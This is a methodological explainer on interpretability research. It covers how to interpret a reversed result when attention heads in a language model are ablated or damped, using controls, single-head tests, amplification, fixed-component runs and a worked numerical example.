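A researcher who starts out fairly confident that a set of heads drives a behaviour shouldn't drop the idea completely after one reversal. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far to move. Suppose the researcher begins with a 60% chance that the heads drive the behaviour, 20% that they suppress it and 20% that they play no role. Now assign each possibility a chance of producing each result (all these numbers are invented):

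| If the heads are | Predicted result | Null result | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Suppressors | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Irrelevant | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

After a reversal, multiply each starting probability by its chance of producing one. This gives $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$ for drivers, $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ for suppressors and $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$ for irrelevant heads. Dividing each by their total, 0.16, gives the new probabilities. The other results work the same way:

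| | Drivers | Suppressors | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the predicted result | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| After a null result | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| After a reversal | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

After the reversal, the most likely explanation is that the heads suppress the behaviour, but there is still an almost one in five chance that they drive it. The reversal also supports the claim that the heads affect the behaviour, because it makes them much less likely to be irrelevant.

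The outcome depends heavily on how often drivers produce reversals. For a small model that tends to overcorrect, the researcher might raise the chance of a driver producing one from 0.05 to 0.30. Given the same reversal, there would then be a 58% chance that the heads are drivers and a 39% chance that they are suppressors. A researcher who knows nothing about how the rest of the model responds therefore can't learn much about the heads from the sign alone.

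A null result shifts these probabilities less than a reversal does, but it can matter more in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, which Victoria Li and colleagues cite among signs that interpretability findings can fail on new data. As the title indicates, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority in response to disappointing results on practical tasks. If a tool is used because it should help with some task, its failure to help is enough to justify working on something else, even without a result in the wrong direction.

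## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Any of the four explanations can account for a single reversed result, so a researcher needs further experiments for which the explanations predict different outcomes. It makes sense to run the easiest ones first, because they may show that there is nothing to explain. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly advise starting activation patching with large parts of the model and tracing individual connections last.

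Most of these tests need a readout that can move slightly in either direction, which is hard to get for behaviours such as hedging. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) have a model write two contrasting responses, such as one in prose and one in verse, and score an intervention by the log-probability of one whole response minus that of the other. The same subtraction with a hedged answer and a confident one gives a readout for hedging. It only compares the probabilities of two fixed answers, so the researcher should also check what the damped model writes.

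### What each explanation predicts

Suppose damping a set of heads raised a readout that it should have lowered. These are the main predictions for six further experiments:

| Experiment | The heads suppress the behaviour | The set pulls both ways | Later parts overcompensate | The intervention or metric is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use another ablation method and matched random heads | Reversal remains, random heads do much less | Reversal remains, random heads do much less | Reversal may shrink or disappear | Reversal disappears, or random heads do the same |
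| Damp the heads singly | Most raise the readout | Some raise it, others lower it | Any pattern | Often no stable pattern |
| Amplify the heads | Readout falls | Readout falls | Falls with standing opposition, rises with a triggered backup | Often rises again |
| Try several values of $\alpha$ | Steady rise as the heads weaken | Usually a steady rise | Steady rise, or a change of direction | Sometimes a sudden jump |
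| Hold later components at their clean values | Reversal remains | Reversal remains | The drop first predicted appears | Depends on the fault |
| Repeat on new prompts | Reversal remains | Reversal remains | Reversal remains | Disappears if it was chance, remains if it was a bug |

Damping heads one at a time is the main way to tell a set of suppressors from a mixed set. Holding later components fixed is the best way to tell either from overcompensation.

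### Change the method and the control heads

The researcher should first check that the code damps the right heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* includes automatic tests that confirm that the intervention changes only the chosen head's numbers and that removing the intervention restores the model's original output exactly.

The next step is to damp the heads toward their mean output instead of zero. If the reversal disappears, zero may have been a poor reference point, although the heads could also suppress the behaviour by a constant amount, which damping toward the mean would preserve. Agreement between methods is more convincing when they have less in common. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* repeated its main experiment with a learned perturbation that used no truth labels, and the same later components responded.

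The random sets should match the selected one in size and layer, as in Huang's audit, but that may not be enough. Selected heads often write more to the residual stream than typical heads, so damping them disturbs the model more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched GPT-2 small's name movers in depth and in how much their removal damaged the task and shifted the model's output.

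When the matched control sets were removed, the method ranked a known backup head above another head only 40% of the time, compared with 94% when the name movers were removed. A disturbance of the same size therefore wasn't enough to expose the backups.

The researcher should match random sets on how much they shift the model's output as a whole. Matching them on the readout would reproduce the reversal by design, because every set would be chosen to raise the readout by the same amount.

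### Damp the heads singly

For a set of ten heads, this takes only ten more runs per prompt. The researcher can then separate the heads that raise the readout from those that lower it, and damp each group on its own.

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) ran a test of this kind on five models that hallucinate when information from different modalities conflicts. Ablating the "driving" heads made hallucinations less common, and ablating the "resisting" heads made them more common. Ablating equal numbers of both gave a rate in between, while ablating random heads barely changed the rate. The paper classified the heads using a measure based on log-likelihood, and ablating them changed the hallucination rate in the direction this measure predicted when the models generated answers on 500 held-out cases.

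A head can look unimportant when damped alone if another head carries the same signal. Ahmad and colleagues saw something similar with neurons. Some of their models had two core neurons, and slightly weakening both at once moved the later components by more than the sum of the movements from weakening each alone. When they weakened only one, the other still carried part of the signal.

Quirke checked single-head results by zeroing random groups of heads. One run zeroed 32 heads at a time in 256 combinations, and a follow-up zeroed 8 at a time in 1,024 combinations to limit general damage. A sparse regression then estimated which heads accounted for the changes. This can reveal a head that matters only when others are missing too.

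### Amplify the heads as well

If weakening a head raises the readout, strengthening it should lower the readout. Stoehr and colleagues require this, counting a set of multipliers as effective only if it pushes the model toward one answer and, when the sign of the intervention is reversed, toward the other. They also want the probabilities of unrelated tokens to stay about the same.

Suppose that damping a set to $\alpha = 0.5$ raises the readout by 0.20. If the model responds in proportion, amplifying the set to $\alpha = 1.5$ should lower the readout by about 0.20. Now imagine that amplifying it raises the readout by 0.15 instead. The two changes split into a part that depends on the direction of the intervention and a part that doesn't:

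$$\frac{0.20 - 0.15}{2} = 0.025 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.20 + 0.15}{2} = 0.175$$

Most of the rise would then come from disturbing the heads in either direction. This could mean general damage on prompts the model gets wrong, or a backup that responds only when a head is badly weakened. Either way, the heads are probably not simple suppressors.

Amplification can't detect every artefact. If zero is a poor reference point, amplifying the component moves it away from zero and reverses the error, so the results look like those of a suppressor. Damping toward the mean is a better test for that problem.

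The researcher should also avoid very large multipliers. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that stronger steering improved performance up to a point, after which performance levelled off and eventually got worse. They added vectors or replaced outputs instead of scaling a head's existing output, but scaling probably has a similar limit. They also had a second model grade whether each response was relevant and fluent, which helps distinguish a real change in behaviour from broken text.

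### Trace the response over several strengths

A single value of $\alpha$ gives only one point on a curve, but seven values, such as 1.5, 1.25, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, show its rough shape.

The curve is most useful near $\alpha = 1$, where the model is closest to normal. If the readout already rises at $\alpha = 0.9$, the heads' total effect in the intact model is negative. They may be suppressors, or later components may always counteract them. If the readout falls at 0.9 and rises only at 0.25, the heads support the behaviour in normal use and the reversal comes from heavier damping.

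The change at 0.9 will be small, but measuring it with a logit readout may not take many more prompts, because the change also varies less between prompts as the damping gets gentler. A pass rate is much less suitable, since gentle damping changes very few answers.

The researcher should plot a curve for each prompt as well as the average. If a backup switches on at a different damping strength for each prompt, the individual curves will have sharp bends while their average looks smooth.

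### Hold later components at their clean values

None of the tests so far can reliably distinguish a suppressor from a driver that later components always overcorrect. In both cases the readout rises when the heads are weaker, falls when they are stronger and changes steadily in between. The difference is in where the change comes from, so the researcher has to stop the later components from responding:

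1. Run the intact model and save the output of every head and MLP layer, along with the normalisation factor.
2. Run the same prompt again, setting each damped head to $\alpha$ times its saved output.
3. During this second run, give all the other later components their saved outputs, and use the saved normalisation factor.
4. Compare the readout with that of the intact model.

Step 2 uses the saved output because the set may span several layers, and a later head in the set could otherwise respond to the damping of an earlier one.

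The total change from ordinary damping then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta D_{\text{total}} = \Delta D_{\text{fixed}} + R$$

$\Delta D_{\text{fixed}}$ is the change with later components held fixed, and $R$ is the further change they cause when they can respond. A suppressor still gives a reversal in the fixed run, because its own output lowers the readout. An overcorrected driver gives the drop that was originally predicted, because later components can't make up for the loss. Gupta and colleagues used a partial version of this test when they prevented backup heads in Pythia from responding.

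When the researcher holds everything else fixed, $\Delta D_{\text{fixed}}$ must equal $-(1-\alpha)c$, where $c$ is the heads' total direct logit attribution, so the fixed run is partly a check on the code. The researcher learns more by comparing its result with the total change, and by letting the heads, the MLP layers and the normalisation step respond one group at a time.

The conclusion can depend on which components the researcher holds fixed. The path patching that Wang and colleagues used lets MLP layers and normalisation change in response to the patch, so a reversal in that setup could come from either.

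*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses a milder version, recording every head's attention weights in an intact run and reusing them during the ablation. Later heads keep reading from the same positions, although what they read there can change. The study's results were similar to those of ordinary ablation. If a reversal persists with the attention weights fixed, changes in where later heads attend probably didn't cause it.

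When the fixed change is close to zero, the damped heads have little direct effect on the answer and work mainly through later components. They could still suppress the behaviour, for example by making a later head write less of the right answer, so this result isn't evidence of overcorrection.

Path patching can find the route through which a component affects behaviour. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) treats a model as a sum of separate paths from input to output. Where several paths share a component, the method gives each path its own copy, so the researcher can change one path without changing the others.

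### Repeat on held-out prompts

The researcher should set some prompts aside at the start and choose the heads, the method, $\alpha$ and the expected direction before testing on those prompts. This matters most after single-head tests. If the researcher picks the two heads with the largest rises out of ten, part of the apparent effect of those heads is probably luck, and the prompts set aside will give a fairer estimate.

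In Huang's larger rerun, for example, the selected heads' extra effect on copying compared with arithmetic fell from 0.139 to 0.056 nats.

Testing on new prompts of the same kind shows only whether the result is stable. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also used prompts of a different kind. For sycophancy, they chose heads using requests to critique writing that the user said they loved or hated, then tested the steering on prompts in which experts share an opinion. A reversal that appears with both kinds of prompt is stronger evidence about the behaviour in general.

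### A worked diagnosis

In an invented example, a researcher expects ten heads to promote a behaviour and damps them to half strength. The readout rises instead, from 0.40 to 0.70 logits.

| Experiment | Change in readout |
|---|---|
| Damp all ten heads toward zero | +0.30 |
| Damp random sets of ten heads | Between −0.08 and +0.08 |
| Damp all ten heads toward the mean | +0.26 |
| Damp heads A and B only | +0.33 |
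| Damp the other eight heads only | −0.05 |
| Damp all ten heads, later components held fixed | +0.24 |

Damping the random sets never moves the readout by more than 0.08, so the rise is more than ordinary disturbance. Damping toward the mean instead of zero preserves most of the rise, so the choice of zero isn't the main cause.

Damping heads A and B alone gives +0.33, and damping the other eight alone gives −0.05. The sum, +0.28, is close to the +0.30 from damping both groups together, so interactions between the groups seem to be small. Heads A and B account for the rise, and the other eight may support the behaviour slightly.

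These are total effects, though, so A and B could still be drivers that later components overcorrect. The fixed run makes that unlikely, because it gives +0.24, which is 80% of the total change, and later components add only 0.06. Since $\alpha$ is 0.5, the ten heads must contribute −0.48 logits directly.

Direct logit attribution would show which heads that contribution comes from. Suppose it gives −0.56 for A and B together and +0.08 for the other eight. Halving these contributions should change the readout by +0.28 and −0.04, which add up to the +0.24 in the fixed run. The researcher can then conclude that the two suppressors, A and B, explain most of the reversal. The set does contain heads with opposing effects, but the eight supporting heads are too weak to matter much.

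If the fixed run had given −0.20 and every other row had stayed the same, later components would have added +0.50, because $-0.20 + 0.50 = +0.30$. The ten heads would have contributed +0.40 logits directly, so the original prediction about their own output would have been right, and overcompensation would explain the reversal.

That result would deserve some suspicion, because later components would have restored 250% of what the damping removed, and the largest average that Gupta and colleagues measured in Pythia was 128%. Before accepting it, the researcher should let the later heads, MLP layers and normalisation respond separately to find out where the +0.50 comes from.

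If A and B are suppressors, the researcher could try to weaken the behaviour by amplifying them. If the cause is overcompensation, damping the ten heads might work as long as the researcher also prevented the later response.

### Where the tests fail

Holding components fixed puts the model in a state it never enters in normal use. Rushing and Nanda warn that even ordinary ablation may produce activations that no input could produce. Holding components fixed can make this worse, because later components behave as if the damped signal were still there. The problem matters more when some components can still respond, because they receive a combination of signals they weren't trained on. It isn't serious when the researcher holds everything else fixed, because the result is then simple arithmetic.

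A useful check on damping a head is to do the opposite and restore its output in a corrupted prompt, as Zhang and Nanda did. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, using the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Replacing the output of the name mover L9H9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. Inserting its normal output into a run with unrelated names raised the logit difference by 2.58, so the head can contribute far more to the answer than replacing it suggests.

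Restoration also gave the two negative name movers the expected sign, with effects of −0.8 and −1.6. But restoring the heads that detect a repeated name had almost no effect, because they depend on other heads that weren't carrying the right signals. Restoration can therefore miss heads that matter.

Single-head effects also need not add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the effect of ablating two heads as

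$$\text{effect}(A \text{ and } B) = \text{effect}(A) + \text{effect}(B) + \text{interaction}(A, B)$$

The interaction can be large enough to reverse the effect of replacing a head. Replacing the backup head L11H2 raised the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model, but lowered it by 0.24 after the researchers had ablated the name movers.

The effect of a whole group of heads can change sign in the same way. Ablating the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 were already ablated. Groups don't always interact this strongly. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, the effects of the writers and cancellers were nearly additive under zero ablation.

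Gentler damping should help separate the heads' individual effects from their interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model grows with how far the intervention moves each of them. By the same logic, the interaction between two damped heads should shrink roughly with $(1-\alpha)^2$, while their separate effects shrink with $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the separate effects would be about 10% of their full-ablation size and the interaction about 1%. This approximation applies to small changes and won't hold for a backup that switches on only past a threshold.

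A head's sign may also be more stable on some tasks than on others. Nam and colleagues fitted gates to Llama 3 models ten times. Depending on the model, 18% to 38% of heads supported maths in every run, but no more than 1.5% supported syntax in every run. A head's sign on a syntax task may therefore depend heavily on which other heads are active.

Several explanations can be true at once, so it is more useful to measure how much each contributes than to ask which one is correct. If the total change is +0.30 and the change with later components held fixed is +0.10, a third of the rise comes from the heads' own output and the rest from later components. The heads' share may itself be the net effect of damping suppressors and weaker supporting heads together. A poor reference point may also have exaggerated both the heads' share and the later components' share.

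### What a report of a reversal should state

A reader can judge a reversal only if the report includes these details:

- The prediction, with its direction and preferably its size, and whether the researcher wrote it down before seeing the results.
- How the researcher selected the heads, and whether the selection method gave each head a sign.
- The ablation method, including the value of $\alpha$, the reference value, the prompts behind any average and the point in the code where the scaling happens.
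- The controls, including how many random sets the researcher used, what they matched and the full range of their effects.
- The readout before and after damping, with an interval, and the separate logits of the right and wrong answers if there are two.
- The sign and size of each head's effect when damped alone, and its direct logit attribution.
- The change with later components held fixed, and exactly which components the researcher held.
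- The explanations that remain, including any that nobody tested.

Huang offers a useful scale for wording the claim, from weakest to strongest: correlation, information that a probe can decode, an effect from an intervention, a contribution specific to the task, and a mechanism. In the worked example, the evidence supports the claim that A and B directly lower this readout. It doesn't show that they are specific to the behaviour, because the researcher never damped them on another task. It also doesn't show what they respond to, which would take work like that of McDougall and colleagues on L10H7.
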